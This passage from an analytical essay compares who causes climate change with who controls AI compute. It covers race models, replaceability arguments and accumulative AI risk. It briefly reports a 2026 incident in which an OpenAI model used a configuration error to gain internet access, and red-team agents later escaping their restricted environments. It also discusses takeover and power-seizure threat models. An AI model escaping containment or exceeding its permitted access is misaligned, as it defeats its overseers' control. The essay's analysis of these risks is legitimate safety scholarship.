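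### Half a billion consumers

When a commuter burns petrol made from Saudi oil, researchers who count emissions by producer attribute the carbon to Saudi Aramco, while those who count by consumption attribute it to the commuter. Both methods are legitimate. *The Carbon Inequality Era* (2020), a Stockholm Environment Institute report that counts by household consumption, acknowledges that there are "many ways to allocate responsibility". But the choice of method greatly changes how many people appear to be behind climate change.

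In *High-income groups disproportionately contribute to climate extremes worldwide*, Schöngart, Nicholls and colleagues (2025) calculated how much each income group's emissions since 1990 had warmed the world by 2020. They took estimates of each group's emissions, subtracted one group at a time, and used a simple climate model to calculate the temperature without it. The world warmed by 0.61°C over those thirty years. The richest 10 per cent of people account for about 65 per cent of that warming, the richest 1 per cent for 20 per cent, and the richest 0.1 per cent for 8 per cent. If everyone had emitted as little as the poorest half of humanity, there would have been almost no additional warming.

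That last result makes it harder to blame the human species as a whole. Chakrabarty's more equal world could have a worse climate, but only if its people lived well above the level of today's poorest half.

If the shares rise smoothly between the richest hundredth and the richest tenth, the richest 6 per cent or so of the world's population, nearly half a billion people, caused half of the warming since 1990. Reaching half of emissions takes a larger group, because the richest tenth produced slightly less than half of the global total in 2019. Few of these people are tycoons. Carbon Brief's *Two-thirds of global warming since 1990 caused by world's wealthiest 10%* reports that everyone in the richest tenth earns more than €42,980 a year, which is an ordinary professional salary in much of Europe. Contributions also vary by country, with the richest tenth of Americans contributing 17 times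 the world average per person and the richest tenth of Indians 1.2 times.

Malm and Hornborg used figures of this kind in 2014, writing that the advanced capitalist countries had 18.8 per cent of the world's population in 2008 but had emitted 72.7 per cent of the carbon dioxide released since 1850. They also reported that, early this century, the richest 7 per cent of people produced half of all emissions and the poorest 45 per cent produced 7 per cent. The newer study by Schöngart and colleagues shows a similar pattern. However, neither set of figures supports Malm and Hornborg's argument as directly as they suggest. Their history blames owners, whereas the richest 7 per cent are mostly consumers. Schöngart and colleagues assign the emissions from firms' investment to the firms' owners but most other emissions to consumers, and they say they are not assigning responsibility for the damage.

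If we count countries by where people burn the fuel, China and the United States together account for nearly half of global carbon pollution, according to the news site ScienceAlert. It takes more countries to reach a similar share of production, partly because countries export oil and gas. Oil shipped from the Gulf, for example, counts toward the production of the country that exports it, but the emissions count toward the country that burns it.

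Climate change looks concentrated if we count fossil fuel producers, who are very few, and diffuse if we count consumers, who number in the billions. Nearly 90 per cent of the emissions that InfluenceMap assigns to producers come from customers burning the fuel they bought, so producers can fairly say that they don't burn most of it themselves. But a commuter in a town without buses has few choices, and producers help write the rules that limit those choices. InfluenceMap also grades companies on their climate policy lobbying. It has graded nine of the ten investor-owned companies with the highest emissions, and five of them score D or worse.

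In 2025 a German court dismissed a Peruvian farmer's claim against the energy company RWE over melting glaciers, but accepted that such a company could in principle be liable for climate damage. RWE accounts for 0.37 per cent of the carbon dioxide emitted from fossil fuels and cement since the Industrial Revolution. By the court's reasoning, an actor can be responsible for its share of a harm even if that share is small.

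### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, equivalent to around five million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The other four shared about 46 per cent, so the three or four largest owners together held half.

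Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent between them. That figure leaves out chips smuggled past American export controls and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. By one estimate, smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024, but it would take millions to change the balance much.

In AI, the company that owns the chips is often not the one that builds the models, whereas in Malm's cotton mills the man who bought the engine generally decided what it would drive. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud providers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the provider. The owners also use much of the computing power they keep for purposes that have little to do with frontier models. Meta uses a large share of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. About half of Google's computing power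 for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies using Google's own models.

AI compute is less concentrated when counted by use. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used perhaps 20 to 30 per cent, including 10 to 15 per cent by OpenAI alone, and the Google and Meta laboratories used about 15 per cent more. The rest went to smaller developers, models that anyone can download, and systems for making images, controlling robots or studying biology, among other things.

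Epoch describes these rough estimates as more tentative than its usual work. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but chips can sit unused for months after they are sold. Depending on the delay, the equivalent of 12 million or 16 million were running, and the developers' shares change with that total.

This picture may also soon be out of date. Each year, OpenAI has roughly quadrupled its compute while the world's stock has tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with a fifth of the total and both kept up that pace, they would have two fifths after two and a half years and about four fifths after five. Epoch offers this only as a naive illustration, and such growth would require an enormous amount of money, but AI compute is at least moving towards the model builders.

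The developers with the most compute don't necessarily make the best models. In May 2026, Epoch judged that Google DeepMind seemed to be behind Anthropic and OpenAI at coding with little supervision but was still competitive, and that Meta was spending heavily to catch up. DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download, was not far behind in quality. The five developers with the most compute are all American or belong to an American company, although DeepMind has its headquarters in London. How quickly others could catch up matters more for whether these developers could be replaced than for how many there are today.

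Comparing those five developers with InfluenceMap's 166 producers would be misleading. Frontier developers are few by definition, because any industry has few leaders. The oil industry would also look very concentrated if we counted only the companies drilling the deepest wells.

### The suppliers behind the owners

There are fewer companies further up the supply chain. Chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei provide the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Most of these companies design chips but don't manufacture them. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, and it depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the finest circuits.

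Few people would say that being an indispensable supplier makes ASML a builder of dangerous AI. Malm doesn't hold James Watt responsible for the choices of the mill owners who bought his engines, and Watt had far fewer customers than ASML's machines have eventual users. An indispensable supplier may be able to stop an industry even though it didn't choose the industry's direction. The supply chain is therefore better evidence of who could prevent an AI catastrophe than of who would have caused it.

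### Whether a share of chips is like a share of carbon

A tonne of carbon dioxide from Saudi Aramco warms the planet as much as a tonne from anyone else, so Aramco's 4.28 per cent of emissions in 2024 fairly approximates its share of the warming that the year's emissions will cause. A company's share of compute doesn't approximate its contribution to AI risk in the same way, because a single training run might add nearly all of the chance that a misaligned AI escapes control, while a thousand data centres running video recommendations might add nothing.

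If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that one builder is enough, a developer with a tenth of the world's compute could cause the catastrophe by itself, whereas no oil company could have warmed the planet alone. Counting the companies that together hold half of the compute understates how concentrated agency is in AI if the danger comes from one very capable system. The count is more accurate if the danger builds up from many smaller systems.

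The contrast can be overstated, because a single fossil fuel producer can be decisive for a particular heatwave, although none is decisive for climate change as a whole. InfluenceMap cites a 2025 study by Quilcaille and colleagues, which found that the emissions of any one of the 14 largest producers were enough to cause more than 50 heatwaves that would otherwise have been virtually impossible.

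The comparison also depends on time, because carbon dioxide stays in the air and a producer's past emissions still count even after it closes. It takes 81 companies to account for half of all fossil and cement emissions since 1750, or only 31 producers if one includes industries that the database records under a whole state. Some of these producers, including the Soviet Union, no longer exist. The world's AI compute, by contrast, roughly tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. The chips a company owned in 2020 therefore make up little of today's total. The AI figures describe who is in a position to create a danger now, and they could change within a few years.

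The fossil fuel figures also rest on better data. Oil and coal companies publish how much they produce, and chemists know how much carbon those fuels contain. Epoch has to estimate chip ownership from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, then convert chips of differing performance into H100 equivalents. Even if its figure of 71 per cent is off by several points, the number of owners needed to reach half the total would change by no more than one or two.

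### Whether "capital" is still the right word

Governments control most of the largest fossil producers, although Malm called his subject fossil capital. Sixteen of the top twenty entries in InfluenceMap's ranking for 2024 are state-owned companies. Three are investor-owned (ExxonMobil, Chevron and Shell), and the other is the Chinese cement industry. State-owned companies accounted for a little over half of global fossil and cement emissions that year, and investor-owned companies for 24 per cent. State-controlled producers have emitted more than investor-owned ones since the 1950s, long before Malm and Hornborg wrote their paper.

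State-owned companies don't always behave like private ones. Emmett Connaire, an analyst at InfluenceMap, says in Sierra Club Canada's *17 of World's 20 Biggest Carbon Polluters Are State-Owned Fossil Companies* (2026) that their mandates often put national revenue and energy supply ahead of cutting emissions. A Marxist could answer that a state selling oil for revenue is acting as a capitalist. That reasonably describes Saudi Aramco, but it is less convincing for Coal India, which supplies fuel to a country where many people still use little energy.

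State ownership also weakens Malm and Hornborg's claim about consent, since Indian voters elect the government that controls Coal India. But Bangladeshis have no vote in India, and many of the other governments on the list are not elected. Elected or not, these governments act as agents. At the climate talks in Brazil in November 2025, a coalition of more than 80 countries backed a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, and Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and India were among those that blocked it. Governments that opposed the plan control 17 of the top 20 producers, according to Inside Climate News. Yet lawsuits have mostly targeted Western oil companies, according to Eco-Business' *Asian state-owned companies dominate global carbon emissions*.

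The owners of AI compute look more like Malm's mill owners, and the word "capital" describes today's AI industry better than it describes most coal and oil production. The five largest American owners are all private businesses with shareholders, and they buy chips because they expect to profit from them. Governments still have some influence over who can compete. American export controls have limited which chips Chinese companies may buy, and Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power. Epoch's figure for China covers all Chinese companies, private or public, so it doesn't show how much of the country's compute belongs to the state. But China owns only about a twentieth of the world total, so even complete state ownership there would leave AI compute mostly in private hands.

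### How much more concentrated AI is

The figures below compare fossil fuel and cement producers in 2024 with the owners of AI compute at the end of 2025. The shares come from InfluenceMap and Epoch AI, and the numbers of AI owners and of countries are calculated from their data.

| Measure | Fossil fuels and cement | AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the largest company | 4.3% (Saudi Aramco) | about 25% (Google) |
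| Share of the five largest companies | 18% | 71% |
| Companies needed for half | 32 | 3 or 4 |
| Home countries needed for half | 5 or 6 | 1 (United States) |

The largest AI owner has about six times the share of the largest fossil fuel producer, and the top five AI owners have about four times the share of the top five fossil fuel producers. It takes eight to eleven times as many companies to make up half the total in fossil fuels as in AI.

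The gap is narrower when measured by the compute that developers use. By Epoch's estimates, the five largest developers use between 35 and 45 per cent of the total. In the fossil fuel industry, it takes the top 15 to 24 producers to reach the same share, or three to five times as many. It probably takes more than five AI developers to reach half of the total compute, but nobody has published good enough data to say how many more.

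AI is therefore more concentrated on every one of these measures, but by a factor of about ten at most. The 32 fossil producers and the half a billion well-off consumers both contribute to climate change, but there are more than a million times as many consumers. Contrasting a few AI companies with billions of people burning fuel therefore compares one industry's producers with another's customers. Frontier AI has a smaller group of owners than its true counterpart, the coal and oil industry, but the group Malm and Hornborg discussed was already small.

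## Are the few builders the cause, or would others take their place?

A developer's share of the world's chips doesn't show what would happen if that developer stopped. People in the oil and AI businesses often say that little would change, because a competitor would do the same work. If so, each firm can deny being the cause of anything, however few firms there are. Whether one firm's stopping would matter depends partly on how separate decisions combine into a danger, which differs between AI and climate change.

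### Tonnes and gambles

Warming rises with the total amount of carbon dioxide people have emitted, whoever emitted it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, estimates about 0.45°C of warming for every trillion tonnes. If a fossil fuel producer closes and nobody replaces its output, the total ends up smaller than it would have been and the planet warms slightly less.

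A takeover by AI, in which AI systems gain control over people and keep it, may need only one system. Suppose that n developers each have an independent probability p of building such a system. The chance that none of them builds one is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of a takeover is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table works this through for five developers. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured such a risk.

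| Case | Chance of a takeover |
|---|---|
| Five developers, each with an independent risk of 2% | 9.6% |
| One stops and nobody replaces it | 7.8% |
| One stops and an equally careful rival replaces it | 9.6% |
| One stops and a rival with a risk of 5% replaces it | 12.4% |
| All share a single flaw, whether there are five developers or four | 2% |

Risks this small add up almost as tonnes of emissions do. Emissions fall by a fifth when one of five equal oil producers closes for good, and the risk falls by nearly a fifth when one of five developers stops for good. This comparison fails when the risks are large. If each developer has an even chance of causing disaster, the total risk is 96.9 per cent with five developers and 93.8 per cent with four, so one firm's withdrawal hardly helps. Yudkowsky and Soares think almost any builder of superintelligence would kill everyone, so it makes sense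 for them to want all the builders to stop together. One firm's withdrawal reduces the total risk most when each developer's risk is between these extremes. If each of the five had a risk of 20 per cent, the departure of one would cut the total by about eight percentage points.

Developers may also share a flaw, which would make their number matter less. Frontier developers train similar kinds of neural network on similar data, and their staff move from one company to another. If the only danger is a fatal mistake in their common methods, either all of them will make it or none will, and a fifth developer adds nothing to the danger from the other four. The risk is probably partly shared and partly independent. If half of each developer's 2 per cent risk came from a shared flaw and half from its own errors, the total risk would be about 5.9 per cent with five developers and 4.9 per cent with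 four.

One firm's exit may not reduce the danger, either because a rival takes over its work or because its rivals were going to make the same mistake anyway. People who say "someone else will do it" usually mean only the first reason.

Nobody can trace a particular tenth of a degree of warming to one company's coal, but after an AI takeover, one developer would have built the system responsible. But the other four would have taken the same gamble and avoided that outcome by luck. Blaming only the unlucky one would be odd, so the group of builders is a better candidate for the cause than whichever member fails first.

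### "If we don't, someone else will"

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper called *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In one example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He admits that his country would do better not to sponsor the research, but says, correctly, that someone equally good would take the job if he refused. Glover judged acts by their consequences, so he couldn't simply dismiss the excuse. He looked for consequences that it leaves out, such as the example a refusal sets for others.

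Another of Glover's examples concerns harms too small to notice. A hundred armed bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager can detect the loss of a single bean, so every bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover argued that if it takes a hundred such acts to do noticeable damage, each person who commits one is responsible for a hundredth of the damage. The German court that considered RWE's 0.37 per cent of historical emissions reasoned in much the same way.

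An oil company can use two excuses, that its contribution is tiny and that others would pump the oil anyway. A frontier developer can hardly use the first if a single training run might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so it has to rely on the excuse that others would build the system anyway.

In the fossil fuel industry, that excuse has become an economic claim that lawyers call market substitution. The claim is that if one company or country leaves its coal in the ground, buyers will burn the same amount from somewhere else. Ordinary economics suggests this is partly true. Less supply raises the price, which encourages other producers to dig more and customers to use less. In a 2014 study of the planned Keystone XL pipeline, Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus estimated that each extra barrel of oil produced would raise world consumption by 0.6 of a barrel. By the same reasoning, other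 producers would replace only about 40 per cent of a barrel that stayed underground. In 2017 an American appeals court called it irrational for the government to assume complete substitution when it leased coal in Wyoming.

Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for AI, where replacement might well be more complete. When an oil field closes, its remaining oil stays in the ground. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so if one of them shut down, the cloud companies would rent the same chips to somebody else. Rivals would hire many of the engineers, and customers could switch to another company's model within days. However, very few organisations know how to run the largest training projects, and some of the engineers might not want to continue the same work.

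Some developers go further and argue that whoever replaced them would be worse. In Bernard Williams's classic example from 1973, George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, learns that if he turns down a job in a weapons laboratory, a keener man will take it and push the research along faster. Anthropic has justified its existence similarly, as a bet that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. In the table, the rise from 9.6 to 12.4 per cent is the effect of a worse developer replacing one that withdraws.

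George's post exists whether or not he takes it, whereas a new AI company usually creates an additional one. OpenAI's founders started it partly because they were worried about Google's lead, and Anthropic was founded by former OpenAI employees who were worried about safety. Suppose four developers each carry a risk of 2 per cent, and a more careful fifth arrives with a risk of 1 per cent. The total risk rises from 7.8 to 8.7 per cent. The newcomer reduces the danger only if it drives out a more careless developer or if the others copy its precautions. Anthropic's defenders say this happens, and it may, but showing that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals isn't enough to prove it.

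### What a race does to the other runners

The replaceability defence also depends on other developers behaving the same whatever one firm does. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model in which developers respond to one another. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, there is a 20 per cent chance of disaster. Each team also has a level of "enmity", which is how much it would mind a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

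A team that cuts its precautions is more likely to win, but its AI is then more likely to go wrong if it does win. With more teams in the race, each is less likely to win, so that risk counts for less in its decision and every team cuts precautions further. In the simplest version of the model, no team knows its own ability or any other team's. If ability varies over the same range as safety and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster in this version is 1 − 1/n for n teams, or 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five.

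Some team always finishes first in this model, so if one dropped out, another would still build the AI. But going from five teams to four lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 75 per cent, because the remaining teams cut fewer corners. A firm could therefore reduce the risk by leaving the race, even if it is right that someone else would build the AI.

In the model, extra teams make the race safer when each team knows its own ability but not the others', and ability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams take risks in that version, and a weak team is less likely to come first when there are more competitors. Armstrong and colleagues also found that halving the enmity between teams in the simplest version reduces the risk from 80 to 60 per cent with five teams and from 50 per cent to zero with two. More surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows its own ability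 or the others'.

The model has a single moment of choice and a single winner. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, presents a more detailed one in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). It follows three developers through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any one developer ruins all three. Each chooses how fast to go by deciding what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Safety research accumulates at a steady rate, so a developer that goes slower reaches each dangerous stage with more safety knowledge, but also spends longer there.

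In Gan's main scenario, the three developers put half their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months, and have a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they chose one pace together to maximise their joint value, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6 per cent. The gap arises because a developer that waits a month bears the full loss from waiting but counts only its own third of the reduction in danger, and may also lose the market. Each developer will therefore delay another month only if doing so reduces the cumulative hazard, a measure of accumulated danger, by at least 8.3 percentage points, whereas developers acting together would delay for a reduction of 0.25 points.

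Gan also works out what happens if a single developer slows down as far as the common rule would require. Its two rivals slow down a little too, from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, rather than filling the gap. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction that the same restraint would achieve if it bound everyone. On these assumptions, the replaceability defence is mostly right that one firm can do little alone, although the firm can still lower the risk somewhat.

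These numbers depend on the assumptions behind them. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research, then set the strength of the competition to produce that result, so the model can't be evidence that competition is that strong. Even the direction of the rivals' response depends on the assumptions. If the commercial prize were smaller compared with what each developer keeps regardless, rivals would respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

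*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which players chose between a safe way of developing a technology and a faster, unsafe one. Their choices depended on what the opponent had just done and on who was ahead, and players who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Players' existing attitudes to risk did not explain the pattern by themselves. People playing a game are not the board of a company, but the result fits Gan's model and the older one in that what "someone else" will do depends partly on what the first firm does.

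In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, and that its benefits may be smaller than its supporters think. They are responding to those who favour a race and see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. If this objection is right, a firm that races because it expects its rivals to do so anyway makes them more likely to race.

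### The pauses of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI's training pause lasted less than a month, so it was a weak test of whether the company is replaceable. Preparing a frontier model takes many months, so a rival could not have taken OpenAI's place before the pause ended.

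The pause did do something that the replaceability defence overlooks. OpenAI used the time to set teams of its own agents to escape from their restricted environments, and they found flaws that nobody had known about. If that work reduced OpenAI's own risk from 2 to 1 per cent, the total for the five developers in the example would drop from 9.6 to 8.7. No rival could cancel the improvement by stepping in, because OpenAI hadn't left. (Whether the risk really fell is harder to say. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in a review of OpenAI's systems, and had not verified OpenAI's repairs when they reported in October.)

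Two months later Anthropic also slowed down, postponing the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff from work on capabilities to projects such as alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, adds that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. Anthropic wants other companies to delay as well, and Gangwar asks whether any will.

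A firm that believed its rivals would instantly fill any gap it left would have little reason to delay. But six weeks is short, and a company near the front may be able to wait that long without falling far behind. The delay is evidence that a developer has some choice, but weaker evidence that its choice changes what the industry does.

How quickly others catch up is more informative, and it supports the builders' defence that others would take their place. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best of these models were, on average, about three months behind the best models of any kind. If that is still roughly right, a leading developer that withholds a model keeps its abilities out of the world for about three months.

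The estimate is now more than a year old, though, and it comes from test scores, which may overstate the followers' abilities. It also assumes that the leaders keep going. Followers can see from the leaders' results what is possible, copy their published methods and train models on their output. If the leaders stopped, the followers might reach today's level in three months and then progress much more slowly without the leaders to learn from.

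Even a short delay has some value if every developer shares it. In Gan's main scenario, a common rule that delayed all three developers by 12 months would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent.

### Whether competition is the cause

Malm's mill owners were probably replaceable too. If one manufacturer had kept his water wheel on principle, his competitors in Manchester probably would not have done the same. This doesn't weaken the fossil-capital objection, because Malm and Hornborg blame a class and the relations between its members, and a class survives the loss of any one member. Marx, whom they follow, wrote in the preface to *Capital* that he treated capitalists as representatives of economic categories and was less inclined than anyone to hold an individual responsible for social conditions he had not made.

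By their reasoning, the defence that any firm in OpenAI's position would do what OpenAI does implies that the explanation lies in the position, which people made. Investors expect a return, a rival can take the customers, and no law sets a common pace. Malm and Hornborg reasoned the same way when they called warming sociogenic. Gan's calculations give a rough estimate of how much the position matters. In the 75 per cent scenario, the chance of catastrophe drops to 12 per cent if there are still three developers but none gains a commercial advantage by arriving early. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, competition for the market accounts on average for less than half of the gap between racing and co-operating. The rest arises because each developer counts only its own share of the danger.

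When executives say that someone else would build the technology, they mean another well-funded company or perhaps a government. Replaceability therefore moves the cause from one developer to the organisations that could take its place, a group still far smaller than humanity. The cause would become more diffuse if more organisations became capable of building the technology, which may happen. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence. Few of them could have afforded a frontier model then or could now, but the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling.

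Competition can have causes other than capital, however. Part of the pressure on American developers comes from the fear that China will get ahead, and governments can race for military reasons even without shareholders. Chakrabarty made a similar point about coal, which socialist states burned as readily as capitalist ones. A Marxist analysis explains commercial competition better than it explains military rivalry between states.

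None of this excuses the firms altogether. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. Neither shooter changed the outcome, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody did wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Five developers who each defend themselves by pointing to the other four are in a similar position, and if all five stopped, the people next in line would need some time to catch up. The developers also have more influence over their situation than mill owners had, since they can lobby for common rules and their own speed affects how fast the others go.

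If a firm argues that someone else would have built the dangerous system, it should also accept that someone else would have found the new drugs, and that it deserves no special credit for them.

### Whether more builders would make AI safer

A world that Chakrabarty imagined in 2014 gives a reason to doubt that spreading power over AI more fairly, beyond a few companies, would remedy the problem. He describes "a more evenly prosperous and just world" with the same number of people, running on cheap fossil fuel. Its climate crisis would have been worse and come sooner, because the poor, who now use very little energy, would be using much more. It is "ironically, thanks to the poor" that people don't emit even more. He concludes that the crisis is a matter of the quantity of greenhouse gas and not inherently a result of inequality.

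Chakrabarty's conclusion depends on the word "prosperous". His imagined world has a worse climate because it is richer as well as fairer. If people merely divided today's income equally, the rich would burn less fuel and the poor would burn more, and nothing in the argument shows that the total would rise much. The argument therefore shows only that achieving justice by making the poor richer would be dangerous. It is reasonable to imagine justice achieved this way, since most people who want a fairer world hope to bring it about by making the poor richer.

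Malm and Hornborg, in their paper of the same year, deny that such a world could exist. They say that not everyone could share in the wealth of high-tech modernity, because it depends on a global division of labour in which some people's work and land are much cheaper than others'. In their view, modern fossil-fuel technology cannot exist without unequal distribution. If they are right, Chakrabarty has imagined a fossil economy without one of the conditions it depends on. Their claim has some force for Lancashire, which relied on cotton grown by slaves, but it is doubtful as a general law. Chakrabarty himself mentions the pride with which poor Indians own a smartphone or a cheap substitute, and washing machines and refrigerators have also spread far beyond the rich countries. The two sides also aren't quite contradicting each other, because Chakrabarty is asking whether warming logically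 requires inequality, while Malm and Hornborg are asking how warming came about.

If fifty countries each had a frontier AI developer, power would be spread far more evenly than it is now. But if each developer had an independent 2 per cent risk of building a system that took over, the chance of at least one takeover would be about 64 per cent. This is the same uncomfortable result as in Chakrabarty's thought experiment, for a similar reason: a fairer distribution leads to more attempts to build frontier AI, much as it leads to more fuel being burned in his example.

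Malm and Hornborg's reply also has a counterpart in AI. Fifty countries could not all have a frontier developer at today's scale, because the world doesn't make enough chips. If they split the existing stock, each would have too few to train the most capable models, and the danger might shrink. But AI can spread more easily than steam power did. A mill owner who copied his neighbour's engine still had to build it and keep buying coal. Once a developer releases a trained model, anyone can copy it at almost no cost and run it on far fewer chips than its training required.

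In 2016, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a further problem with having many actors, the unilateralist's curse. It arises when each member of a group can take some step alone and all of them are trying to judge whether it would do good. In one of their examples, a group of scientists has accidentally made a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think it too risky to publish the discovery, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, so the others can no longer keep it secret. The person who acts is the one with the most favourable opinion of the step, and in a large group that opinion is likely to be mistaken.

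More developers may mean more danger even if none of them is greedy or in a hurry. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each developer has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that its new system is safe to release, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one makes the mistake is 41 per cent with five developers and 88 per cent with twenty. Some developers will also be greedy or in a hurry. The 2020 survey found that people who dismissed safety concerns ran several of the 72 projects, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that those prepared to abandon safety may be the first to succeed.

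The main argument against having very few builders is that they might misuse AI that works as intended. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that a small group could use advanced AI to seize a country. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, and a workforce of obedient AI systems would remove that obstacle. A single developer would also have no competitor with the skill and motive to point out its mistakes. The formula for five gambles leaves out these risks because it counts only takeovers by AI as failures, so a takeover by the owners would count as a success.

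Open publication looks like a way to have many builders without a race. In Gan's model, if every developer published each advance immediately, nobody could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace they would have agreed on together. Real releases come late and leave things out, as Gan acknowledges, and foreign rivals can read them too. Bostrom worried in 2017 that openness would have nearly the opposite effect, because it keeps competitors close together and leaves the front-runner no lead to use for precautions. The two arguments are more compatible than they seem, because complete openness removes the reward for coming first, while the partial openness that exists in practice may keep the reward and shorten the lead.

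The number of builders may matter less than whether any of them can set its own pace. In Gan's main scenario, going from three racing developers to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 per cent, and going to four or five raises it to 81. A rule that binds all three lowers the chance to 6 per cent without removing any of them.

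## Can AI risk also come from many actors, as warming does?

In the example of five developers who each risk a takeover, the danger begins when one of them trains the wrong system. Some researchers think AI could ruin civilisation without such a moment, through the separate decisions of companies, governments and users. If they are right, a list of frontier developers leaves out most of the people involved, and AI risk looks more like climate change.

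### Disasters that build up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. In a decisive catastrophe, an extremely capable AI causes this abruptly. The usual illustration is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which gets rid of humans because they might switch it off and because it can use the material in their bodies. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions build up over years and weaken the institutions people rely on, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh thinks that defining a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", as the philosopher Toby Ord has done, leads people to overlook the slower path.

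She calls her own scenario the "perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, trust erosion, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. It takes place in a near future where AI runs much of daily life, including mirrors and refrigerators. Fake videos become almost impossible to tell from real ones, and propagandists use them to swing elections and stir up unrest. Criminals break into household devices, first to steal identities and later to attack power grids and communications. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments monitor everyone in the name of national security, so people censor themselves and stop trusting public institutions. Financial firms sell AI-designed investments that buyers can't tell from safer ones, and trading programs make market swings sharper.

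Each of these problems looks survivable by itself. Then cyberattacks black out whole continents. The weakened markets crash, riots break out, and people exposed to years of disinformation resist efforts to restore order. Faulty AI systems spread the disruption to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with domestic crises to co-operate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

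Nobody builds a superintelligence in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Propagandists, criminals, security ministries and financial firms do most of the damage, and many of them know that they are hurting or deceiving someone, whereas a driver who burns petrol isn't trying to harm anybody. The scenario has far more culprits than a takeover by one developer's AI, but most people in it are only victims.

The last step, from a terrible crisis to a permanent collapse, is the least convincing. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that today's world is much more tightly connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but the world recovered from it. She accepts that the hypothesis needs further testing, for example with computer simulations.

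*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, a position paper from October 2026, uses "accumulative" for harm that develops as people's conversations with AI repeat and build on one another. Ordinary users help produce this harm, although they are also the first people it affects. The paper warns that such harm is hard to recognise and to attribute, and it offers its scenario as an illustration rather than as evidence that the harm is happening.

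### Handing over control one task at a time

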